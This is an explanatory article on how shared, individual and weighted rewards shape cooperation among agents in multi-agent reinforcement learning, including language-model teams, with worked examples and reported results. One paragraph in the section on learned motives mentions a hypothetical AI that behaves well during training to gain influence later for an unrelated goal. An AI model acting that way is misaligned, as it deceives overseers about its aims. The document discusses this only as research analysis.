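# Team-Shared and Individual Rewards in Multi-Agent Training, and the Cooperation Each Produces

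## What are the three ways of rewarding agents that learn together?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to train teams that play video games or control robots. They also use it to study how cooperation arises among individuals who could each do better by not cooperating, an older problem from economics and evolutionary biology. The designer of such a system can give all the agents one common reward, reward each for its own results, or include other agents' results, with some weight, in each agent's reward. This choice affects whether the agents cooperate. It may also affect whether an agent that has learned to help others helps them for their own sake.

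In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each state, it gives a probability to every available action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

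return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

A Markov game extends this to several agents. They all act at once, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it changes as they learn. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

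Their example of the mixed case is football. If the players care only about winning, each will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player also gets a bonus for every goal they score, some will shoot when they should pass, although scoring still helps the team. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, individual gain directly conflicts with the team's result. The game becomes a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if all defect.

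### Shared, individual and selected rewards

Under a shared team reward, every agent on the team receives the same score. If five agents defend a building and it stands, all five get the full reward, including one that wandered off. No agent can gain at a teammate's expense, because their rewards are always equal. But when one agent does something useful while another does something harmful, a single score can't separate their effects. Working out which agent's actions caused the result is called the credit assignment problem. If training fails to solve it, the team may end up with a "lazy agent" that learns to contribute little because it receives the team reward anyway.

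An individual reward depends on what happens to one agent and goes to that agent alone. In an apple-gathering game, an agent might get 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for the apples others pick. This is easier to learn from than a shared reward. The agent still has to take the others into account, since they compete for the same apples and may do work that makes more apples grow. Cooperating can therefore increase an agent's own reward. But as Du and colleagues point out, training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to give good collective results in a mixed-motive game without a further mechanism.

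The third way adds a social preference, a term in an agent's reward that depends on what other agents receive. A designer can fix the size of that term by hand, or an outer process can find it by selection, copying and mutating reward functions while the agents learn from them. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) takes the second approach, using two loops. In the fast loop, five agents drawn from a population of 50 play an episode of 1,000 steps, and each policy learns from the game's own reward plus an extra term. A neural network with two hidden nodes computes the extra term from the rewards that all five players have recently received or expect to receive. In the slow loop, a genetic algorithm copies the better-scoring networks and makes small random changes to the copies, so no one has to set by hand how much other players' rewards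 count.

### The sharing weight, worked through in one game

One formula covers the shared case, the individual case and everything between them:

agent i's reward = (1 − τ) × own score + τ × team average

The sharing weight, τ, runs from 0 to 1. The formula comes from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where OpenAI called it "team spirit" and used it to train a team of five agents to play a video game. At τ = 0, each agent gets its own score, which is individual reward. At τ = 1, each gets the team average. The average is the total divided by the number of agents, so the two rise and fall together, and τ = 1 amounts to a shared team reward on a smaller scale. Some team scores, such as a win, have no individual parts to mix.

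The prisoner's dilemma is about the smallest game in which τ makes a difference. It is a Markov game with one state, one step, two players and two actions, a special case that *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls a matrix game. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

When both players make the same move, each player's own score equals the average, so mixing changes nothing. Only the unequal outcome moves. Its average is 2.5, which gives:

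- lone defector: (1 − τ) × 5 + τ × 2.5 = 5 − 2.5τ
- lone cooperator: (1 − τ) × 0 + τ × 2.5 = 2.5τ

| One player's move | The other's move | Reward at τ = 0 | Reward at τ = 0.6 | Reward at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a defector, cooperating gives a reward of 2.5τ and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when τ is above 0.4. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5 − 2.5τ, so cooperating is better only when τ is above 0.8. Whatever the other player does, defecting is therefore better when τ is below 0.4, and cooperating is better when τ is above 0.8.

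Between the two thresholds, each agent does better by playing the opposite of the other's move, as in the game of Chicken. At τ = 0.6, the game has two stable outcomes in pure strategies, each with one cooperator and one defector. The cooperator scores 0 but receives a reward of 1.5, which would drop to 1 if it defected too. Two identical learners with a partly shared reward can therefore settle into unequal roles, with a joint score of 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

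The gap between 0.4 and 0.8 comes from these particular payoffs. At τ = 0, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which the lone defector gets 4. Defecting then gains 1 point either way, so the two thresholds coincide. The paper describes sharing by the fraction s of its own reward that each player keeps, with the rest going to the others. For two players, s = 1 − τ/2, because a player gets back half of whatever it puts into the average. The paper's threshold of s = 3/4 is therefore τ = 0.5.

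For n players the conversion is s = 1 − τ(n − 1)/n. Larger games have no payoff table to read a threshold from, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They first trained seven agents on individual reward, then gradually raised the amount shared, in steps, until the group performed about as well as it did at its best. The games were Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if the agents leave some unpicked, and Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Their estimates convert to sharing weights of roughly 0.8 for Commons Harvest and 0.85 for Clean Up. These are based on five training runs per game, and longer training or more runs might shift them somewhat.

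A threshold of this sort shows which behaviour is rewarded more, but the agents may not learn that behaviour. In Commons Harvest, seven agents trained on what was effectively a team reward gathered fewer apples in total than a single trained agent had gathered alone. All seven would have received more reward if six had stayed idle and out of the way. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating agents that learn independently.

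### Reward, fitness and learned motive

People discussing cooperative agents often confuse the reward used to update an agent, the fitness used to select reward functions, and the motive the agent ends up with.

Reward is the number a policy learns from during training, and fitness is the number an outer process uses to decide which reward functions to copy. The two can differ a good deal, as *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows with a single agent on a six-by-six grid that has food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every time step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, letting an agent learn from each and adding up the resulting fitness. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised the agent for being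 thirsty while hungry. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only.

The same separation holds with several agents. In one version of the system that Wang and colleagues built, all five players in an episode use the same reward network, which is kept or discarded based on their combined return. Policies are selected based on each agent's individual return. "Selected for the good of the group" accurately describes the fitness of those reward networks, but not necessarily the reward that a network computes or what an agent trained on that reward aims at.

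A learned motive is what a trained agent's decisions aim at. Nobody writes it down; training produces it, and it may not match the reward. One reason is that many systems have an actor-critic design, in which one learned component chooses actions and another, the value function, estimates how much reward will follow. *Reward Function Design* explains that such a system generally uses this estimate, not the true reward function, to evaluate complex plans. The estimate approximates the reward in situations like those in training but diverges from it in unfamiliar ones.

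Another reason is that the same behaviour can come from many motives. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which concerns advanced AI systems, describes several that would do equally well in training. One system might seek reward for its own sake, another might behave well to gain influence later for some unrelated long-term goal, and a third might have a bundle of narrower aims that each happened to be rewarded. These systems would act alike in training but could act very differently afterwards. The post argues this without measurements, and researchers dispute whether trained agents pursue reward at all. For the small networks in the apple games, the bundle seems the most natural description, though even "aims" may be too strong a word, since an agent that cleans whenever the river looks dirty may have no aim concerning anyone.

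### Helping for another's sake, and two look-alikes

An other-regarding motive is a learned motive to value another's outcome in itself, not as a means to something else. Two other motives can produce the same helpful acts.

Agents can help others as a means to their own gain, as in Clean Up. In a run that Willis and colleagues recorded after training on individual reward, three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples as soon as any grew, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. This may look like devotion to the public good, but the cleaner received a share of the reward for every apple the others picked. Its behaviour does not prove a selfish motive, but concern for the others is not needed to explain it. In the earlier paper, Willis and colleagues present their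 method as a way for rational agents to maximise collective welfare while pursuing their own interests.

The other look-alike is helping as a means to a team score. The agent aims at the joint objective, the single quantity that all the agents are trained to raise, and a teammate's success matters because it adds to that quantity. Such an agent isn't selfish in the ordinary sense, since it may accept a heavy loss to itself, but it would impose the same loss on a teammate just as readily.

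At τ = 1, agents with these three motives would make the same moves in training, so an observer couldn't tell the motives apart. An agent that aims at its own reward cooperates because cooperating earns it more whatever the other agent does. An agent that aims at the team score ranks the outcomes the same way. An agent that values both players' scores equally and for their own sake does too, because the two scores add up to the team total.

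The three agents can behave differently once the reward is gone. Designers commonly stop updating the policy when training ends, and the agent then acts on whatever motive it has. Suppose the agents now play the prisoner's dilemma with no reward sharing, and know it. The agent that aims at its own gain faces the payoffs at τ = 0 and defects. The agent that aims at the team score keeps cooperating with a teammate, but has no reason to help a stranger whose result doesn't count toward any score, and has some reason to harm that stranger if the team would benefit. The agent with an other-regarding motive has a reason to help the stranger too, at least if its concern extends that far and helping does not require giving up too much. An agent with only a habit of cooperating would also help the stranger, as long as the situation resembled the ones it was trained in.

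## What does a shared team reward teach agents to do?

Agents that share a team reward sometimes fail to cooperate, often because they can't tell which of their actions helped. A conflict of interest can't be the cause, since they can't gain at each other's expense.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe the difficulty of learning from a shared reward when each agent observes only its own surroundings. An agent's reward also depends on what its teammates do elsewhere. If a teammate scores a goal out of view, the agent receives what Sunehag and colleagues call a spurious reward for whatever it happened to be doing, even if it was standing still. The teammates' behavior also varies because they are learning and sometimes try actions at random, and a single agent can't distinguish this variation from chance events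 in the game.

### The lazy agent in numbers

Suppose five agents, A to E, are sent to search a building for parcels, and each parcel is worth 5 points to the team. An agent that searches has a 50% chance of finding one parcel. In one episode, A and B each find a parcel, C and D search but find nothing, and E stands still. The team scores 10, so each of the five agents receives a reward of 10.

A simple learning rule makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. Under this rule, E gets a reinforcement of 10 for standing still, as much as A gets for its successful search. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average score so far. If that average is 8, all five agents, including E, get a reinforcement of 2.

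E can learn to search eventually, because the team averages 12.5 when E searches and 10 when it doesn't. But the luck of the other four agents typically moves the score by about 5 in either direction, which hides a difference of 2.5. For that difference to reach twice its standard error, E needs about 36 episodes of searching and 36 of standing still. If E received points only for its own parcels, four episodes of each would be enough. With a shared reward on a team of 100, it would need about 800 of each. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the teammates don't change their behaviour in the meantime.

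E's laziness is a failure of learning, since E would receive 2.5 more on average if it searched. E is therefore not a free-rider in the economist's sense, who gains by leaving the work to others.

Unequal skill can make the problem worse. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. Once one player has become the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player usually leads to a worse result than a pass, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and gets no practice. The same thing happened in their experiments when a single learner controlled both agents. One agent learned something useful, the other agent's exploration interfered with it, and the second agent learned to stay inactive.

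### Dividing the credit

Value decomposition, the repair that Sunehag and colleagues propose, treats the value of the team's situation as a sum of one value per agent:

team value ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Q₅(h₅, a₅)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far, aᵢ is its action, and Qᵢ is the output of that agent's own network. During training, the program adds up the values of the five chosen actions and compares the total with the team reward plus an estimate of future rewards. It then adjusts all five networks to reduce the difference, without needing a separate score for any agent.

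Training can teach E to search even though all five networks receive the same error. Suppose the networks of A to D already assign searching a value of 2.5 each, while E's network assigns 0 to both searching and standing still. When E stands still, the values add up to 10, which is correct on average. When E searches, they still add up to 10, but the team averages 12.5, so training raises all five values. The values for A to D are then too high whenever E stands still, and training lowers them again. E's value for searching changes only in episodes when E searches. It settles about 2.5 above E's value for standing still, so E starts to search.

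After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network. These separate choices also maximise the sum of these values, so the team needs no central controller. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2018) compared nine designs on seven two-player maze tasks. Every design with value decomposition did better on average than both independent learners and a single learner that chose both agents' actions.

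The method's weakness is that adding up a separate value for each agent can't capture how their actions interact. If a crate takes two agents to lift, for example, the value of one agent's lifting depends on whether the other lifts too. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a learned function that combines the agents' values and also takes the state of the whole game into account. Its one restriction is that the team value may never fall when an individual agent's value rises.

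Difference rewards, an older idea, change the reward itself:

agent i's difference reward = team score − team score if agent i had done nothing

In the parcel example, this gives:

| Agent | What it did | Shared team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found a parcel | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| B | Found a parcel | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| C | Searched, found nothing | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| D | Searched, found nothing | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
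| E | Stood still | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

C and D get no more than E in this episode, but over many episodes they average 2.5 while E stays at 0. The score subtracted to calculate an agent's difference reward doesn't depend on what that agent did, so anything the agent does to raise its difference reward raises the team score by the same amount, and the agents' interests remain aligned.

In this example the difference reward equals the value of the agent's own parcels, but it isn't an individual reward. If D had been about to pick up A's parcel, A's difference reward would have been 0, because the team would have had the parcel anyway. An agent that picked up no parcels but held open the only door to both would have earned 10.

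In practice, difference rewards are limited by the need to know what the team would have scored if an agent had been absent or acted differently. A designer with a simulator can sometimes rerun the episode. Other methods train a network to predict the team's reward from everyone's actions, then query it with one agent's action changed. Difference rewards also handle duplication badly. If two agents guard a door and one would be enough, removing either changes nothing, so both get 0. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every sub-team it might have joined. It would give each guard half the credit, but the number of sub-teams to evaluate doubles with every added agent.

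### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, dealt with the noisy signal by raising the sharing weight during training. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2018) built most of the reward from figures that human players follow, such as a hero's wealth, kills and deaths, and raised the sharing weight from 0 to 1. One run from that period was set to start at 0.2 and end at 0.97.

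OpenAI started the weight low so that each hero could more easily learn which of its own actions led to reward, then raised it so that heroes would take their teammates' situations into account. At a weight of 0.2, a hero's reward rises by 0.84 for each point it scores and by 0.04 for each point a teammate scores. Leaving gold to a teammate therefore increases the hero's reward only if the teammate gets about 21 times as many points from it as the hero would. At 0.97, the hero gets 0.224 for its own point and 0.194 for a teammate's, so the teammate needs to get only about 15% more from the gold.

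Although the heroes had no channel for sending each other messages, they repeatedly gave up one of their own lanes, the paths along which the teams advance, to take control of one of the enemy's. They also gave early gold to support heroes, who usually get the lowest priority for it on human teams. A professional commentator who played against the system told OpenAI that it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

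*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games that the humans abandoned. Copies of a single network controlled all five heroes and received nearly identical inputs, so they avoided much of the uncertainty about teammates that hampered Sunehag's agents. The wins show that a team trained with an almost fully shared reward can play extremely well, but not how much the sharing contributed. In some games, partial sharing works better than full sharing.

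### Shared against individual reward in a foraging game

Researchers often assume that a cooperative task calls for a shared reward. Atrazhev (2023), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, tested that assumption in level-based foraging, a grid game in which every agent and every piece of food has a level. Agents can collect a piece of food only if the levels of the agents next to it add up to at least the food's level. Under the shared reward, every agent received the sum of all the agents' rewards. Under individual reward, only the agents that helped collect the food received a reward. The experiments used two or three agents with full or limited vision, ran each setting ten times, and tuned separately for each type of reward.

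| Algorithm | How the agents learn | Effect of switching to individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | Each learns action values alone | Conflicting accounts |
| IPPO | Each learns a policy alone, in small limited steps | Better in all but one setting |
| IA2C | Each learns a policy alone, without that limit | Worse |
| MAPPO | As IPPO, with a value estimate that sees everything in training | Better |
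| MAA2C | As IA2C, with a value estimate that sees everything in training | Worse |
| VDN | Value decomposition by a sum | Worse |
| QMIX | Value decomposition by a learned combination | Better, with the highest peak scores |

For IQL, the published discussion reports an improvement under individual reward, while the results section reports a decline on the larger grids.

Atrazhev found that individual reward generally made the learning signal more variable than shared reward did. IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX seemed to benefit, perhaps because the variation kept them from settling early on a mediocre policy, while IA2C and MAA2C became unstable. In the two-agent settings, both agents had to be present to collect any food, so they received rewards at the same moments under either scheme. A conflict of interest is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in those settings.

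The foraging results reversed when Atrazhev had the agents control batteries in a simulated district of homes. There, MAA2C worked best with individual reward and MAPPO did better with the shared one. So for a task without much conflict of interest, the better reward seems to depend on the learning algorithm and has to be found by trial.

### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Language models that work in teams can also become lazy. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two copies of a model take turns at a maths problem. One copy plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the reasoning steps. The pair receives a single reward, based on the final answer, and training applies it to every turn.

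The reasoning agent was often lazy, returning blanks or copying and summarising what the planner had written, even though an empty reply gave the planner less to work with on its next turn. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

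Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divided each turn's update by the number of turns in the conversation. An opening move is therefore reinforced three times as strongly when the conversation succeeds in two turns as when it succeeds in six. Empty replies tend to make conversations short, so they benefit from this. The paper adds that the formula also favours short conversations among failures, but its own inequality implies the opposite, because each turn in a short failure is penalised more. The explanation therefore has to rest on the successes.

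Their remedy removes the division and adds two rewards. One depends on how much a step influences the next, averaged over similar steps in different attempts, an idea loosely borrowed from the Shapley value. The other is for a restart command that lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work. The agent earns this reward when restarting makes the model more confident of a correct answer or less confident of a wrong one. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the original team, ReMA, averaged 52.0% accuracy over seven maths benchmarks, below the 55.1% of a single agent trained alone. The repaired team averaged 58.4%.

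Both main repairs seem to matter. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3%, against 47.9% with the old division restored and 45.3% without the influence reward. But a misleading step also influences what comes next, so the reward for the final answer has to favor influence that helps.

Training methods still rarely assign credit to individual messages. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, selected 84 works relevant to training teams of language models. Only two attached a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimated what would have happened without the message.

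### Training only the orchestrator

The company Moonshot avoided this problem in Kimi K2.5 by training only the orchestrator, the agent that splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them at the same time. It can create up to 100 subagents, according to Kimi's announcement. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier version of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as information about its environment. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did its job, or a wrong one that they all failed. Because only the orchestrator learns, training doesn't have to divide credit among the subagents.

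The orchestrator can still learn to do all the work itself, which the developers call serial collapse. To discourage this, it gets a bonus early in training for creating subagents. It could collect that bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so it also gets a bonus for subtasks that subagents complete. Both bonuses shrink to zero by the end of training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

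The developers also limit time, counting each stage as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, which favours an even division of work. If three subagents take 10, 10 and 40 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 41 steps; if each subagent takes 20, it counts as 21. By the developers' own figures, the swarm scored 79.0% on broad search tasks, against 72.8% for a single agent, on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These results show what one agent can learn about delegating, but the subagents learned nothing about cooperating.

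### Paying for the team's best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, return to training every member. Their teams consist of copies of one small language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. (Avalon-M1, another 2026 system with a collective reward, builds in a chief executive that hires specialists.) Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can send messages to its teammates. All of them receive the same reward:

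team reward = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the text allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its text allowance gets 0.875, one that succeeds using all of it gets 0.75, and one that fails gets 0. The formula penalizes text only when the team succeeds, because penalizing it after failures would reward a struggling team for giving up early.

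The reward depends on the team's best answer, not on the sum or average of its members' results. Jha and colleagues reject the sum because it would reward a team merely for being larger. An average would reward each agent for being right itself, which would encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree. When only the best answer counts, an extra agent is useful only if it improves the team's chances.

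Eight teams try the same problem, and the method compares each team's reward with the average of the eight. It equally reinforces all text from every member of an above-average team, including a member that contributed nothing. Over time, the reinforcement cancels out for behaviour that is equally common in good and bad teams.

In one task, each of four agents received a private number, and at least one agent had to submit all four in order. The task suits a shared reward because no agent can complete the list if two never send their numbers. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams trained to imitate successful examples and 13% for teams in which each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Under individual reward, agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether.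 Sending a number helped only an agent's teammates, which created a social dilemma that the shared reward removes.

In the other task, finding the exit of a branching maze, individual reward did about as well as shared reward, and the difference was not significant. Any agent could reach the exit alone, and reports from teammates helped each agent earn its own reward. Removing messages still lowered the success rate of teams with a shared reward by 19 percentage points.

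The advantage in the number task lasted when the teams grew to 12 agents, although all methods struggled at 16. The gap between 93% and 13% is very large, but Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, on two tasks and with small models. The result is good evidence that a shared reward can teach agents to pass on information that is useless to the sender. It is much less certain whether it would do so in a long project, where one silent member hardly affects the outcome.

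### Cooperation without separate payoffs

When training succeeds, a shared reward teaches agents to divide the work. In the maze, every agent saw the doors in the same order, and teams without messages tended to crowd through the first door. These teams did much worse when the exit was behind the third door. Agents in teams with messages claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished, and their teams did about equally well wherever the exit was.

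A shared reward also teaches agents to help each other when helping raises the team's score. Suppose agent A gets stuck in the parcel search, and B would have to give up one episode of searching, worth 2.5 points on average, to free it. The shared reward favours a rescue if A will afterwards bring in more than 2.5 points. In the last episode, it favours leaving A stuck. Both agents are expendable in this sense, since the reward would also favour B getting stuck if that earned the team 5 points.

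How the points are spread among the agents also has no effect on a shared reward. Ten points earned by one agent count the same as two earned by each of five, so fairness matters only if the designer writes it into the score. Because the agents have no separate payoffs, they have nothing to bargain over. An agent that withheld help to punish a lazy teammate would lower its own reward by as much as the teammate's.

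## What cooperation appears when each agent is rewarded only for itself?

Agents with separate rewards can gain at each other's expense, but they can also withhold help from a partner that gives none in return. After ordinary training, they usually exploit each other in social dilemmas. Some other training methods produce reciprocity, where agents cooperate only as long as their partners do.

### Why independent learners defect

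In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, individual reward favours defecting. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember earlier moves, so cooperating can earn a higher return. Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects) and a discount factor of 0.9, a partner that always cooperates has a return of 30. A partner that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, for a return of 14.

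Independent learners seldom discover this. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a "naive learner", which adjusts its policy to raise its own return while treating the other agent's policy as fixed. Suppose two naive learners start by choosing at random, regardless of earlier rounds. Cooperating then earns 1.5 points a round on average, defecting earns 3, and neither move affects what the partner does next. Both agents therefore learn to defect more often. As they do, defecting earns less than before but still more than cooperating, so they continue until each gets 1 point a round.

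A naive learner would learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, but it has little reason to become one. Cooperating with a partner that already cooperates earns it 2 points a round less than defecting. The benefit comes later, once the partner has learned that cooperation is reciprocated. A naive learner ignores this benefit because it treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, so two naive learners never teach each other to cooperate.

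Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, so they defected almost constantly.

Independent learners strongly tend to defect, but they don't always do so. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a simple learner playing against itself can learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after rounds in which their moves differed. The result depends on the learner starting with optimistic estimates of its rewards.

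### Language models become greedy too

Language models might do better than small networks trained from scratch, because they have picked up cooperative habits from human text and later training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models played three two-player games of ten rounds each.

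One game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls. Each kind of item was worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players knew all the values. Each player stated how many items it wanted, without discussion.

Piche and colleagues designed one game themselves, Trust-and-Split, which adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message, then both simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to them. If the player with the winning hand always gets all ten coins, each player averages 50 points a round, because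 each wins half the time and gets 100 points for a win. If both always request all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing hand, for an average of 27.5.

Every model trained on individual reward ended near the greedy payoff in every game. The models' initial tendency to cooperate was clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest game, where all of them started above that level and training reduced their cooperation. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while before falling back to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

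### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues had proposed a remedy for small networks, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent takes its partner's next learning step into account:

naive learner: raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA learner: raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

V₁ is agent 1's expected return, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two agents' policies. Δθ₂ is the update agent 2 would make next to θ₂ if it were a naive learner trying to raise its own return. This update depends partly on how agent 1 behaves, so agent 1 can influence it. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential partner.

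The LOLA update adds a correction to the naive one. The correction multiplies two quantities: how much agent 1's return would change if agent 2's policy shifted, and how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next learning step. For example, if agent 1 starts to reciprocate cooperation, agent 2's next step will be towards cooperating, which raises agent 1's return. The correction accounts for that gain, which the naive update misses.

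Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA agent gained more.

LOLA has practical drawbacks. The basic version needs access to the partner's parameters. In a grid game where each agent should leave coins of the other's colour alone, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other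 without adapting in turn. For language models, the main obstacle is the computation required, which Piche and colleagues say scales with the square of the number of parameters.

### Advantage Alignment, term by term

A later method, *LOQA* (2024), avoids simulating the partner's learning step. It assumes that the partner chooses actions more often when they promise it a higher return, and trains the agent to influence those returns. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a small change in the ordinary update. In ordinary training, the credit for an action is its advantage, meaning how much better the return is than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term:

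credit for agent 1's action now = A₁ now + βγ × (sum of A₁ over earlier rounds, discounted) × A₂ now

"A₁ now" is the ordinary credit, based on what the action does for agent 1. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has been doing, with recent rounds counting more. "A₂ now" is how much better or worse agent 2 does than expected after the current action. γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term, so β = 0 gives the ordinary update.

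Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9, and agent 1 did 2 points better than expected in the only earlier round. Agent 1 now takes an action that leaves itself 1 point worse off than expected and agent 2 better off by 2 points. The sum over earlier rounds is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the added term is 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 3.24. The total credit is −1 + 3.24 = 2.24, and training makes the helpful action more likely. If agent 1 had instead done 2 points worse than expected in the earlier round, the added term would be −3.24 and the total −4.24, so training would make the action less likely. After a round that went badly for agent 1, the added term favours actions that harm agent 2.

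The aim is to influence the partner's future behaviour, but the formula uses earlier rounds because the partner learns from what followed its own past actions. If agent 2 cooperated in round 3 and agent 1 repays it in round 5, agent 2's return from cooperating in round 3 goes up, so agent 2 will cooperate more in later games.

Agent 1's reward is still its own score. Agent 2's gains enter the update only because they influence agent 2, and they count for or against an action depending on how things have gone for agent 1. A reward with a fixed positive term for others would always count them in favour. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update contains the same kind of product of the two agents' advantages. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Training requires information about the partner's rewards, but the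 trained agent acts without it.

### Who exploits whom

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and compared it with two alternatives in Trust-and-Split. They trained one set of agents on individual reward and another on the sum of both players' scores, which is a shared team reward. All the agents were copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the researchers trained each type eight times. The average scores per round were:

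| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Summed reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Summed reward | Advantage Alignment | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

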